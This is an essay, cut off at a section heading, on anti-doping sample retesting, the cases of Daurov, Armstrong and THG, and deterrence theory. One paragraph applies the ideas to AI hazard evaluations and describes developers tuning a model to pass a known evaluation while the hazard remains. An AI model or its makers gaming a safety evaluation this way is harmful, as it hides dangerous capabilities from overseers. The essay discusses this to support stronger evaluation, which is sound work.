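# Deterrence by tests that do not yet exist: evidence from anti-doping and its bearing on AI hazard evaluations

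## How a stored sample can convict an athlete years later

Retesting is the second analysis of an athlete's blood or urine sample, months or years after its collection, with newer methods or new information about what to look for. Sports bodies use it to detect doping, the use of banned substances or methods to improve performance. Most of them follow the World Anti-Doping Code. Governments and the sports movement founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, WADA issued the Code a few years later, and federations and national anti-doping organisations soon adopted it (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024, *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*). The Code allows these organisations to store samples for up to ten years, and a stored sample keeps its full legal force throughout (WADA press release, 2020). An athlete who passes every test in use today may therefore still lose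 a medal in the 2030s, though it is much less clear whether that prospect deters anyone from doping.

Storing samples for later testing predates the ten-year rule. *Retesting the anti-doping samples* (Kuuranne and Saugy, 2016) reports that French authorities began storing urine samples from the Tour de France at the end of the 1990s, and that a 2005 reanalysis of samples from the 1999 race found several cases of synthetic EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. The test for synthetic EPO was first used officially at the Sydney Olympics, a year after the riders gave those samples. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) began freezing all its samples at the 2004 Athens Games, for up to eight years, and the 2015 edition of the Code allowed ten.

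### One sample, from 2016 to 2026

Soslan Daurov, a wrestler from Belarus, finished fifteenth in his weight class at the 2016 Rio de Janeiro Olympics. He gave a sample on 12 August, and a WADA-accredited laboratory analysed it during the Games and reported it as negative. These details come from dennews.bg's *Откриха анаболи в пробата на Ивет Лалова*, a Bulgarian news report that reproduces a statement by the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs the IOC's anti-doping programme.

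Laboratories test for a standard menu of substances, and a longer menu can mean fewer samples tested for the same money, according to a comment in WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026). Daurov's negative report meant only that the laboratory had found none of the substances it looked for with the methods it had in 2016.

Each sample fills two sealed bottles, A and B, so that a second analysis can check the first. What remains after analysis goes into cold, secure storage, and the laboratory keeps records of who has handled it. Kuuranne and Saugy explain that storage costs money, so organisations with small budgets have to choose which samples to keep by assessing risk. By contrast, ITA (2026) announced that every sample from the Milano Cortina Winter Games goes to a central facility for up to ten years.

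WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) allows only WADA or the organisation that ordered the collection to direct further analysis of a sample after a negative report. Any other body with authority over the athlete needs permission from one of the two. The rule is unchanged in the new edition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026).

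The ITA chose which Rio samples to retest based on the physiology of the sport, the individual athlete, the country's risk level and information from its investigations. It planned to start with athletes who were still competing, so that results would arrive before the 2024 Paris Games, and to run a second round in 2025 (ITA, 2023). The second round had a deadline because, under Article 17 of the Code, no case may begin unless the organisation has notified the athlete, or reasonably tried to, within ten years of the alleged violation (quoted by the law firm Global Sports Advocates).

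Daurov was notified more than six months before the deadline. Laboratories in Lausanne and Cologne had carried out the new analyses, and his sample contained a metabolite (a substance into which the body converts a drug) of dehydrochlormethyltestosterone, or Oral-Turinabol, a steroid known from East Germany's state doping programme. The date of collection determines which year's prohibited list applies, and the steroid was already on the 2016 list. But Kuuranne and Saugy note that most categories on the list are open and cover any substance of similar structure or effect, so even a designer steroid that no laboratory had heard of in 2016 could count as prohibited.

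The case then followed much the same procedure as any other. An athlete may ask for analysis of the B-sample and offer an explanation. If the B-sample confirms the finding, or the athlete does not ask for the analysis, the case goes forward as a confirmed violation, as ITA (2024) set out for an earlier group of Rio retests. The athlete's federation imposes a provisional suspension, and the ITA refers the matter to the Anti-Doping Division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport. On 20 October 2026, ten years and two months after Daurov gave the sample, the ITA reported that the court had confirmed the violation and disqualified his Rio results.

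Daurov had only a fifteenth place to lose, but an athlete who commits a violation at a competition loses any medals, points and prizes from it. Under the 2027 Code, the standard ban for a steroid is four years. Daurov was one of seven athletes in that batch, and one of ten in the ITA's (2026) count for the whole Rio programme. The others included a Lithuanian weightlifter with a bronze medal and the Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova, who finished eighth in the women's 200 metres. According to the Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026), the fastest runner to miss that final was Ella Nelson of Australia, who had finished third in Lalova's semifinal. The 200 metres was the only Olympic event of Nelson's career, and the retest came too late for her to run in the final.

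### Why a negative result can turn positive

Sometimes a retest succeeds because the right test was invented after the sample was first analyzed. Soon after the 2008 Beijing Games, two laboratories introduced a method for detecting CERA, a third-generation form of EPO. They reanalyzed all the blood serum samples from the Games and found seven positives from six athletes.

Perhaps more often, the drug was already detectable, but the trace in the sample was too faint or of a kind the test did not look for. The detection window is the time after use during which a test can still find a substance or its traces, and it depends on the test as much as on the drug. Kuuranne and Saugy give the example of metandienone, another steroid, for which a team in Cologne identified a new metabolite that remained detectable in urine for up to 19 days after a single 5 mg dose. Findings of metandienone then rose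 from about 12 to 15 a year in 2003–2005 to 68 in 2006, although the number and origin of the samples hardly changed. A Russian laboratory using newly discovered metabolites of Oral-Turinabol reported 15 positives, and the two older markers would have revealed only five of them. That work was in print by 2012, but Daurov's sample still tested negative in 2016, so a later refinement of the test or a more sensitive laboratory probably exposed him. The ITA credits most of the seven findings to technical advances.

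New intelligence can also lead to a conviction from a stored sample, even if the chemical tests have not changed. Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* that a laboratory has to know which substances athletes might be using. That knowledge may arrive late, from an informant or a police file. The anti-doping organisation can then retest the stored samples for those substances.

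Storing a sample can make up for the limits of laboratory methods at the time, but not for collecting it on the wrong day. If the athlete stopped taking the drug early enough that no trace remained, the sample will stay negative however much the tests improve.

### Unannounced visits, undisclosed methods and future tests

Testers rely on unannounced visits to catch the athlete on the right day. Under the Code, an athlete may have to give a sample at any time and in any place, though between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. testers should normally have a serious and specific suspicion. Leading athletes must file their whereabouts so that testers can find them. Even if such an athlete knows every method in the laboratory, he can still get caught because he does not know when he will be tested.

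An undisclosed method is a detection method already in use whose existence or details the authorities have not made public, so the athlete does not know what the laboratory can detect today. The Code allows such surprises because laboratories may, on their own initiative, look for prohibited substances outside the standard menu, and these findings are as valid as any other. An undisclosed method can produce a positive result in the first analysis, within an ordinary testing cycle.

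A future test does not exist when the athlete takes the drug, and even the chemists do not know whether one will be developed within ten years, or for which drug. This helps the authorities in one way, because an insider can leak an undisclosed method but not one that has yet to be invented. However, the authorities also cannot promise that a test will ever come.

Arguments about retesting often treat different deterrents as the same, because all of them leave athletes unsure whether they will get away with doping. But evidence that one deterrent works does not show that another does. If surprise visits keep athletes clean, the reason may be that a tester could arrive tomorrow, and a test that has not yet been developed poses no such immediate threat.

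### Detection and deterrence

Testing is meant to detect athletes who have doped and to deter those who otherwise would. In the statistics, successful deterrence looks a lot like failed detection, because both lead to few positive tests.

Westmattelmann and colleagues put the share of positive tests at about 0.7 to 1.2%, while most estimates of the share of athletes who dope lie between 5 and 18%. The share of positive tests changed little from 2022 to 2024. It was 0.77% in 2022 and 0.80% in 2023, when laboratories analysed 12.5% more samples, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. WADA's figure for 2024, which also appears in the French anti-doping agency AFLD's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), was 0.78%.

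Some simple arithmetic shows how little such a rate can settle. Leave false positives aside and suppose that testers sample dopers as often as everybody else. Then:

positive rate = prevalence × chance that a doper's sample tests positive

If 0.78% of samples test positive and 5% of athletes dope, a doper's sample tests positive about 16% of the time. If 18% dope, the figure is about 4%. If deterrence worked so well that only 0.78% doped, the same positive rate would mean that laboratories caught all of them. The published rate is the share of athletes who dope multiplied by the chance that a doper's sample tests positive, so it can't settle an argument about either one.

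The metandienone figures favour failed detection, because if use of the drug held steady, the older method had been missing roughly four in five of the cases that the new one found. Lauritzen and Solheim, however, report that the annual number of samples grew by 35% between 2012 and 2019 while the number of positives grew by only 6%, and they suggest that more testing may have deterred more athletes from doping. Positives could also have grown more slowly than samples because the extra samples came mostly from athletes with little reason to dope.

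Part of the gap also arises because the two rates count different things. Prevalence is a share of athletes and the positive rate is a share of samples, and many athletes give several samples a year. In Lauritzen and Solheim's example, twenty athletes give two hundred samples and one comes back positive, which is 0.5% of the samples and 5% of the athletes. The prevalence figures are uncertain too, since one research synthesis cited by Lauritzen and Solheim found estimates from 0 to 73%.

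Even a reliable estimate of how many athletes dope would not show how much testing deters doping. If the figure were 10%, one would still need to know how many would dope without testing, which no laboratory measures.

### Certainty, severity and delay

Deterrence theory, which comes from the study of crime, holds that the effect of a punishment depends on its certainty, severity and delay. Certainty is the probability of detection and punishment, and deterrence depends on the athlete's own estimate of it. Severity is how harsh the punishment is. Delay is the time between the act and the punishment, though researchers usually refer to its opposite, "celerity", or speed. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that perceived certainty has to reach at least 30% before a sanction becomes a credible threat. They also explain that speed should matter because a quick sanction is easier to connect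 with the offence.

Retesting makes punishment more certain but slower. The longer a sample is stored, the more likely it is that somebody will invent a new detection method or talk to an investigator, but the later any punishment arrives. Westmattelmann and colleagues place this trade-off at the centre of their work on stored samples. Kuuranne and Saugy add that a conviction after ten years may reach a new generation of athletes, who learn less from it. The ITA started with active athletes when it worked through the Rio samples, which allowed some punishments to arrive while they could still interrupt a career. In public, the agency presents the long wait itself as a threat. A statement on the website of Sport Resolutions, an arbitration service for sport, reads, "Cheaters should never feel safe, not now, not tomorrow, not in ten years." A list of convictions cannot confirm that athletes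 feel this threat.

The same problem arises for AI companies. A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. A developer who knows the evaluation in advance can adjust the model until it passes while the hazard remains, much as an athlete can time a drug around a known detection window. Nobody can adjust a model to an evaluation that does not exist yet, and an evaluator who kept a copy of the model could run a new evaluation on it years later. Would expecting this change what a developer does now, or would the gains from an early release outweigh the risk of a finding that might come late or never?

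## The case that unknown tests deter cheating

An athlete who knows which tests a laboratory runs can find out beforehand whether he will pass them. As the American security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Lance Armstrong Accused of Doping* (2005), he cannot do this when his sample is stored and may be retested with methods that do not yet exist. Athletes who dope have to beat today's tests, and Schneier thought they would now also have to consider tests "that might be invented in the future". He compared retesting to police exhuming a body for a new kind of forensic analysis, and to using a new code-breaking technique to read decades-old messages.

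Schneier (2006), in *Drugs*, set the argument out more fully. The doctors who develop a new doping drug may know exactly what the laboratories will look for, so they can run the same tests and adjust the drug until it passes, but they can't do that with a test nobody has invented. Schneier applied this to baseball, where he believed players were taking human growth hormone because no urine test for it existed. He wrote that the way to stop them was to take blood samples and keep them until a test was ready, which the players' union had refused to accept.

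However, Schneier did not expect stored samples to end doping. He described doping as a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two athletes does better by doping, whatever the other does, so both dope and neither gains an advantage. He ended the article by predicting that athletes would keep doping, and he ended *Lance Armstrong and the Prisoners' Dilemma of Doping in Professional Sports* (2012) the same way. The threat of a later test changes the outcome only if it makes doping the worse choice for each athlete. Schneier did not use game theory to calculate how large the threat would have to be.

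### What became of the Armstrong samples

Schneier's example was Lance Armstrong, the American cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times in a row from 1999. The French national anti-doping laboratory began reanalyzing the 1999 samples in 2004, as research to refine the urine test for EPO. It chose the 1999 samples because it had already used up those from 1998 and a judicial inquiry had sealed those from 2000, according to Cyclingnews' *L'Equipe doping story opens can of worms*.

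The laboratory did not know whose urine it was testing, but in August 2005 the newspaper L'Équipe used Armstrong's doping control forms to match six samples containing EPO to him. WADA later explained that the UCI, cycling's world federation, had released the forms to the paper with his consent.

The UCI then hired a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman, to investigate. In 2006 he cleared Armstrong and called it "completely irresponsible" to treat the results as evidence (CBS News, *Armstrong Cleared Of Doping Charge*). Among other things, the laboratory had not confirmed its findings with a second sample. WADA objected that Vrijman had judged a research project by the rules for disciplinary cases. The UCI itself later set up an inquiry, which found that the federation and Armstrong's team had been heavily involved in drafting Vrijman's report (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015, *Report to the President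 of the Union Cycliste Internationale*).

The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) obtained the laboratory's figures and published them in 2012 in its *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*. One criterion for a positive result was that "basic" variants made up at least 85% of the EPO in a sample. Armstrong's six samples ranged from 88.7% to 100%. USADA accepted that these results might not count as a positive test on their own, so it used them to corroborate its witnesses, who included eleven of his former teammates. Armstrong lost all his results since August 1998. The eight-year time limit then in force had run out for the 1999 race, but USADA argued that his efforts to conceal the doping had suspended the limit.

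The later test exposed Armstrong, but the finding counted against him only after thirteen years and a great deal of testimony. It also can't have deterred him in 1999 if he did not know that anyone would keep the samples. Schneier himself, writing in 2005, was surprised that laboratories kept them.

### THG and the tests of 2003

The steroid THG (tetrahydrogestrinone), an entirely new molecule, shows how a drug can be designed around known tests. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Intentional Doping of the Worst Sort’ Found Among U.S. Track Athletes* explains that laboratories at the time identified steroids by their molecular weight, so a chemist who altered the molecule could make it undetectable until someone identified the new version. Patrick Arnold, a chemist and bodybuilder, had searched the older scientific literature for steroids that researchers had made but no company had ever sold, according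 to the University of Bristol's *THG*. One was norbolethone, which athletes believed to be undetectable because nobody was looking for it. Don Catlin, who ran the Olympic drug-testing laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), identified norbolethone in 2002.

Both drugs were linked to BALCO, a Californian supplement company. A supplier can also check whether a drug is detectable by sending a user's urine to a private laboratory. BALCO was a client of one such laboratory, Quest Diagnostics. Quest's director of sports testing later said that he had never been comfortable with BALCO but had no evidence that it was "pre-testing" athletes. There is better evidence of intent to evade the tests. According to USADA, an arbitration panel found that the sprinter Michelle Collins had used THG and other drugs partly to "elude the drug testing that was available at the time".

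On 5 June 2003 a track coach anonymously called USADA about the steroid, and a used syringe arrived the next day. Catlin's laboratory found an unknown steroid in the residue within two weeks and worked out its structure in July. Catlin told the Los Angeles Times that the work had taken eight people two months. The authorities kept quiet while athletes competed at the World Championships in Paris that August, according to The Irish Times' *Testing times*.

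USADA then ordered retests of about 550 samples, some 350 of them from the US championships in June. Laboratories had already cleared some of the athletes who now tested positive, as Rayburn (2003) reported in *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid*. By 23 September UCLA had reported five positives for THG. The review of the championship samples also found several cases of modafinil, a stimulant. Most THG bans lasted two years, though the runner Regina Jacobs received four.

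This is good evidence for Schneier's point about verification, since a drug built to pass every known test failed a new one within months. It is weaker evidence about distant threats, because the retests came only about three months after the championships and depended on a coach who decided to talk. Without his syringe, the samples might have stayed negative for years.

### How the risk builds up

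When samples are stored, an athlete who passes a test still has to worry about that sample. He can't verify that he is safe, even after he stops doping. If he stops at 25, a sample from his last month on the drug can still convict him at 35, and nothing he does in between will make that less likely.

Each further sample adds to the risk, though perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose an athlete gives 20 samples while using one drug, and each has a 5% chance of turning positive later. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one positive would be:

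1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But they are not independent, because all 20 samples stay negative if nobody invents the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody invents it, and that it would then detect the drug in half of the samples. Each sample still has a 5% chance of turning positive, but the probability of at least one positive is now only about 10%. More samples can't raise the risk above the chance that somebody invents a usable test. An athlete who uses several drugs runs this risk with each one, so the argument applies more strongly to elaborate doping programmes than to a single well-chosen drug.

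A new test can also expose many past users at once, as the test for THG did. This should make users of a popular drug more likely to be caught than users of a rare one, since laboratories have more reason to look for the popular drug and more old samples that contain it.

Doctors and suppliers have the same problem as athletes. USADA found records of more than a million dollars in payments from Armstrong to a company controlled by the doctor Michele Ferrari. A doctor can tell a rider how to pass this season's tests, but he can't honestly guarantee that the rider's samples will still look clean in 2036. If the rider understands this, the doctor's advice should be worth less to him. The doctor also has to worry that a client who fails a retest will name him.

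### What the athlete has to know and believe

Retesting deters an athlete only if he knows that laboratories keep samples and believes that his will be retested. Marty and colleagues recommended that cycling retest samples systematically whenever new science became available, and publicise the retesting well. They wanted a mandatory retesting programme for every sample. A rule that only permits retesting lets athletes assume that nobody will bother. The rules also have to cover the drug. When the THG story broke, baseball could not have retested its players for the drug, because the league and the union had agreed a list of banned steroids that could not change during the year.

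The athlete must also care about losses that may be years away. A retest can take back his medal, but not the benefits he has already had from it. *Dethroned* (Grossman, 2025) gives the example of the women's 1500 metres at the 2012 London Olympics, where the gold medal now belongs to the runner who originally won bronze. The athletes who lost their medals had already enjoyed the ceremony, the national acclaim and the financial opportunities.

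Finally, the argument fails if athletes can pick a method that is likely to stay undetectable. Schneier gives several examples of tests that arrived quickly. Aranesp, a variant of EPO, went on sale in 2001, and a test followed in 2003. For Mircera, a later variant, the gap was about a year. THG and another designer steroid, madol, were detected less than two years after their introduction into sport. But this list can only include drugs that have been detected, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Growth hormone took longer. Schneier dates athletes' use of it to the 1980s, and in 2006 he still described the blood test as some way from working. That gap is longer than the ten years for which the Code now allows samples to be stored.

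Athletes can also change how they dope. Marty and colleagues report that riders turned to very small, controlled doses after cycling introduced the biological passport, a record of each rider's blood values over time. Armstrong knew better than most that an old sample could be used against him. Yet an expert who examined his blood values from the 2009 and 2010 Tours for USADA put the chance that they occurred naturally at less than one in a million. The values pointed to transfusions of his own blood, which leave no foreign drug for a later test to find.

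### What officials and scientists claim

Anti-doping officials often speak as if deterrence were obvious. Dick Pound, then head of WADA, called the discovery of THG "a serious warning for cheaters" because it showed that new tests could find supposedly undetectable substances. He wanted athletes to take it as a warning, but he had no evidence yet that they did.

Kuuranne and Saugy, who both come from anti-doping laboratories, write that retesting is regarded as a powerful deterrent. They cite a roadmap for introducing the 2015 Code in support, but their own figures are about detection. They add that the effect depends on when the retests happen and how well the authorities communicate the results.

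Marty and colleagues made the strongest claim, writing that retesting is "perhaps as great a disincentive to riders as today's testing", and even more so for successful riders. A rider with more titles plausibly has more to lose. Their commission had interviewed 174 people, so this was an informed opinion, but they gave it as a judgement in a list of recommendations. When they described what had changed riders' behaviour, they credited more targeted testing, tests outside competition and the biological passport.

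The same inquiry found a hint that riders worry about future tests. A box on the doping control form lets a rider allow anonymous use of his sample for research into new detection methods, and the commission heard that riders leave it blank more than 95% of the time. They may fear what the research would find, but a clean rider might also refuse, since a newspaper identified Armstrong's samples after they had been used anonymously in research. Even a rider who fears new tests may keep doping and withhold his urine from researchers.

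### Whether a late accusation is fair

Schneier raised an objection to his own idea. An athlete accused on the basis of years-old urine can't take another test to clear his name, so he has no real defence. Schneier suggested that worried athletes could regularly deposit urine with a third party, but this would help only if someone independent had watched them provide it and kept it secure ever since.

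Grossman replies that a fresh test is often impossible even a day later, and that the athlete's protection comes from the B-sample. The rules for stored samples also require an independent witness when the laboratory opens and divides the sealed B-sample because it can't complete the whole analysis on the A-sample, according to Kuuranne and Saugy. In Armstrong's case, the requirement to confirm a finding kept USADA from relying on the 1999 results alone.

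I think this reply answers only part of the objection.

A B-sample can show whether the substance was in the urine, but not how it got there. The British skier Alain Baxter lost an Olympic bronze medal in 2002 because of a nasal inhaler, and Schneier also mentions cyclists who tested positive after taking adulterated supplements. An athlete who hears of a positive result within days may still have the inhaler or the rest of the supplement, but after ten years he probably has neither and may struggle to remember what he took. Kuuranne and Saugy add that retired athletes can be hard to reach or to persuade to attend the analysis.

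The fairness of late accusations also matters for deterrence, because the threat of a retest works only if athletes who dope have more to fear from it than clean athletes do. If clean athletes believe a retest of an old sample could ruin them too, they have less reason to stay clean.

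## The case that late and uncertain punishment deters little

An athlete who knows that his sample will be kept frozen for ten years may still not fear retesting much, because the rewards of doping come this season, while the punishment may come in eight years or never. Sceptics of retesting can argue that even an athlete who weighs the gains and losses carefully will often decide to dope.

### How delay shrinks a threat

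Discounting means giving a gain or loss less weight the further off it lies. Economists usually describe it with a yearly discount rate, which works like an interest rate in reverse:

present value = probability × loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose a positive test would cost an athlete 100, in whatever units he cares about, and he thinks it is 30% likely. If the punishment came at once, the threat would weigh 30. With a delay, it weighs less:

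| Discount rate | Loss after one year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.6 | 20.3 |
| 25% | 24.0 | 5.0 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, better detection can make up for the delay, since a 42% chance of losing 100 after eight years weighs about as much as a 30% chance of losing it after one. At 25%, even certain detection is not enough, because a certain loss of 100 after eight years weighs only 16.8, while a 30% chance of losing it after one year weighs 24.

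These rates are only illustrations, and the strength of the sceptical argument depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. An athlete whose funding depends on next season's results may well have a rate nearer 25%.

The criminologist Ray Paternoster applied this reasoning to doping at a symposium described in *USADA Science Symposium 2015 Part Two* (Bowers, 2015). He said that because the rewards of doping are immediate and the sanctions delayed, anti-doping organisations have to counteract athletes' tendency to give delayed sanctions less weight. He suggested messages that make athletes imagine now the regret they would feel later. Bowers, who was USADA's chief science officer, added that slow investigations and arbitration also weaken deterrence.

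Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment matters more than its speed. This gives some support to retesting, which makes punishment more certain but slower. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Durlauf and Nagin also find strong evidence that certainty deters crime, but they point to studies in which more police meant less crime. A police officer on the corner makes arrest both more likely and more immediate, so those studies can't show how well a likely but distant punishment would work.

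### What a retest cannot take back

A positive test during a competition can stop an athlete from enjoying his win at all. After a retest, he has already enjoyed it. A criminology paper, *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory* (2011), gives two versions of an offender's calculation that capture the difference. In the first, he keeps the benefits even if the authorities catch him, so the offence pays when:

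benefits − p × costs > 0

Here p is the probability of punishment. In the second version, he gets the benefits only if he escapes:

(1 − p) × benefits − p × costs > 0

Suppose doping brings an athlete benefits of 40, punishment brings a loss of 100, and the probability of punishment, p, is 30%. If a positive test cancels the benefits, doping has an expected value of −2, so the athlete is better off not doping. If the athlete keeps the benefits, the expected value is +10. If the punishment also comes eight years late, at a discount rate of 5% a year, the expected value rises to almost +20.

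Real cases fall somewhere between the two versions, because an athlete caught by a retest loses the medal and the prize money but keeps the acclaim and income of the years in between. Westmattelmann and colleagues describe the same problem for the clean athletes who should have won. These athletes speak of "lost moments", such as the podium and the media attention after a big victory, which nobody can fully restore years later. Financial compensation usually falls short too, and the doped athlete keeps much of what the clean athletes lost.

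### Athletes near the end of a career

A ban takes away future competitions, so it does little to an athlete who has none left. Consider a 33-year-old who plans to retire after the next Olympics. A positive test beforehand would keep him out of his last Games. If a retest catches him eight years later, he is 41 and already retired, so a four-year ban changes nothing. The worked example kept the loss at 100 however late it came, but for this athlete the loss shrinks the later he is caught. A 20-year-old caught after the same delay would be 28 and might lose the best years of his career.

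Older athletes may also have more reason to dope. In *The Final Frontier of Anti-Doping*, Engelberg, Moston and Skinner quote an athlete for whom doping was the simple choice if you needed it to "make your career last longer". Retesting may therefore be least effective at deterring some of the athletes most tempted to dope. They can still lose their medals and reputation, which may matter a great deal to someone who has become a coach or commentator.

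### What athletes who doped say about deterrence

Few researchers have interviewed athletes who doped, partly because such athletes are hard to find. Engelberg and colleagues report that Kirby, Moran and Guerin searched newspaper archives, autobiographies and doping reports for their 2011 study and ended up with five participants, all elite athletes from road cycling, mountain biking and weightlifting. Some had tested positive, and others had admitted after retiring that they had doped. When discussing what deters doping, they mentioned guilt and shame most often.

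Engelberg and colleagues recruited 18 Australian athletes, mostly at national level, 15 of whom were still competing. Eight were bodybuilders and three were powerlifters. All 18 had taken a doping test, but the authorities had caught only two. The athletes did not regard bans or fines as effective deterrents, and often mentioned moral reasons instead. One said that hardly anyone faces a test and that those who do "know how not to get found". Others thought that fear of getting caught could be a strong deterrent.

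Guilt might deter athletes where a distant ban does not, because it follows from the act itself. The athlete can expect it soon and can't avoid it by passing a test. Canterbury Christ Church University's *Imagining future guilt helps athletes turn away from doping* describes one attempt to use this, an intervention that teaches young athletes about the emotional consequences of doping before they decide whether to dope.

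Shame is different because it often depends on detection. One of the Australians said that "being caught and called a drug cheat would stop most athletes". This athlete feared disgrace more than a ban, but a test could still cause that disgrace. Athletes surveyed by USADA likewise felt that losing status and reputation was at least as damaging as losing eligibility, according to Bowers in *USADA Science Symposium Part Three*. Counting shame as evidence against testing is therefore misleading.

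Shame also depends on other people's disapproval. The Australian bodybuilders estimated that 81% of athletes in their sport used performance-enhancing drugs. One athlete who had tested positive said that teammates, coaches and doctors did not judge him and that people thought he had just been unlucky. In such a sport, a positive test would bring little disgrace, whether it came promptly or late.

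The 11 Swedish elite athletes in *Doping, risk and abuse* had all received sanctions for using steroids. They described consciously managing their drug use to avoid detection. They had therefore taken the tests into account, which helps Schneier's argument for retesting. The Australian interviews can't show whether a future test would have worried anyone, because the interview topics included detection and sanctions but not stored samples.

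### Moral belief against the threat of sanctions

Strelan and Boeckmann (2006), in *Why drug testing in elite sport does not work*, used perceptual deterrence theory, which holds that people respond to the punishment they expect, whatever the real risk. They gave 116 elite Australian footballers and soccer players a hypothetical scenario about using a banned drug and compared how much different considerations influenced their decisions. The players' moral beliefs influenced them more than the threat of sanctions did.

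A summary in *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) reports that drug testing and criminal penalties had little influence, and that material loss was the strongest of the threats. This matters for retesting because it can take back prize money but usually not the other income an athlete has earned in the meantime.

This study avoids one weakness of the interviews, because the researchers did not select players for having doped. However, the players' hypothetical choices had no consequences, and they may have wanted to appear more principled than they would be with a contract at stake.

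Strong moral beliefs can also make sanctions look weaker than they are. In USADA's survey, 39% of athletes would not have doped whatever they stood to gain or lose. The threat of sanctions can't change these athletes' behaviour, so its average effect across all athletes will look modest even if it influences many of the other 61%. The athletes who matter for anti-doping policy are those who might dope but have not decided, and an average over everyone is a poor measure of the effect on them.

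### Where the 30% threshold comes from

Lauritzen and Solheim cite a 30% threshold for the perceived certainty of punishment, which retesting may not meet because a future test may never arrive. They took the figure from a 2017 article by Bowers and Paternoster, but criminologists had proposed a 30% threshold more than forty years earlier.

In 1974, Charles Tittle and Alan Rowe compared crime rates in Florida's cities and counties with clearance rates, the share of known crimes that police clear by arrest. Bailey (1976), in *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies*, reports that they found a tipping point at a clearance rate of 30%. The median was 32.5 felonies per 1,000 people in counties below that rate and 11.7 in counties above it.

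This is weak evidence for a general threshold. The study covered one state in one year and combined all felonies. A county with little crime can spend more time on each case, which would produce the same pattern without any deterrence. According to Bailey, Tittle himself later concluded that the clearance figures were probably terribly biased.

When Bailey repeated the analysis with arrest figures for 1972, the threshold differed by crime. Rates of breaking and entering began to fall once arrests passed 25%, while robbery rates mostly stayed above average until arrests passed 75%. A later study of Virginia, *Deterrence and the tipping effect*, also found a tipping point, but at a relatively low level of certainty.

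The claim about athletes concerns what offenders believe, which none of these studies measured. *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory* did measure it, comparing the risk that serious youth offenders perceived with the offences they reported. Higher perceived risk was associated with less offending only above a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%, and the association became much stronger near the top of the scale. This is better support for the 30% figure, though the paper warns against reading the relationship as causal.

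Teenagers who steal cars or get into fights are very different from an Olympic cyclist with a doctor. Athletes plan their doping, and the rewards and punishments are different. In the earlier example, with benefits of 40 and a punishment of 100, a prompt test that cancels the benefits makes doping unprofitable once p passes about 29%. If the athlete keeps the benefits, p has to pass 40%. If the punishment also comes eight years late, at a 5% discount rate, p has to pass 59%. Anti-doping bodies therefore can't treat 30% as a fixed target, and it may well be too low when punishment comes late.

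USADA's computer model of deterrence also includes a tipping point, a level of testing below which there is little deterrence. The tipping point is an assumption of the model, so the model's results are not evidence for it.

Retesting could still deter some athletes even if a 30% threshold applied to them. Suppose an athlete thinks ordinary tests have a 10% chance of catching him, and retests of stored samples add a separate 10% risk. His total risk is 19%, which is still below the threshold, so the retests don't deter him. If he puts the ordinary risk at 25%, the same retests raise the total to 32.5%, which may deter him. Retesting would then work best where ordinary testing was already fairly good.

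### Mid-career bans, lost medals and the missing athletes

Some athletes do receive bans while they still have careers to lose. Just over 1% of competitors at the 2016 Rio Olympics had already served a doping penalty, according to *Unsportsmanlike conduct* (2016), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. But about a quarter of them won medals there, so a ban does not always ruin a career. Most of the Australians whom Engelberg and colleagues interviewed had started doping early in their careers. If that is typical, many athletes who dope would still be competing when a retest exposed their doping, especially if it came after only three or four years.

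In the 2018 survey by Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 146 German cyclists and track and field athletes rated longer bans 4.0 out of 5 for effectiveness, second only to better detection methods. The same article reports that retests of about 1,100 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught around 100 athletes, who lost at least 75 medals. A champion who built his reputation on one of those medals still has something to lose after he retires, but it is harder to know whether he thinks about this when he decides to dope as a young athlete.

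The interviews also include only athletes who doped, so they leave out anyone whom testing deterred, and more interviews of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose 100 athletes feel tempted to dope, fear of testing stops 80 of them, and the other 20 go ahead. A researcher who interviews only those 20 will conclude that tests do not deter anyone. The same bias affects the evidence about guilt, because guilt did not stop these 20 either. When the Australians praised moral deterrents, they were answering a question about what could deter "an athlete", and their own morals had not kept them from doping.

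Studies of wider groups are more favourable to testing. *Drug testing in sport* (2010) found that a large proportion of elite athletes in Australia considered it an effective deterrent. *Athletes’ and coaches’ perceptions of deterrents to performance-enhancing drug use* surveyed 488 elite athletes and 92 coaches, and the coaches consistently found the deterrents less credible than the athletes did. The coaches' doubts could weaken the threat, since an athlete may ask his coach how likely he is to get away with doping. Both studies asked about deterrents that can take effect while an athlete is still competing. Athletes give retesting only a moderate rating.

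## What game theory and simulation predict about storing and retesting samples

In the examples so far, the chance of detection was fixed. In practice, an anti-doping agency chooses how often to test, and its choice depends on what it expects athletes to do. Economists study this with an inspection game, a model in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other chooses whether to check, each anticipating the other. In the basic version, a harsher punishment does not reduce doping. The results are more hopeful in a model designed for stored samples, but only because the agency in that model always carries out the retests it has announced.

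### Why a harsher punishment may not reduce doping

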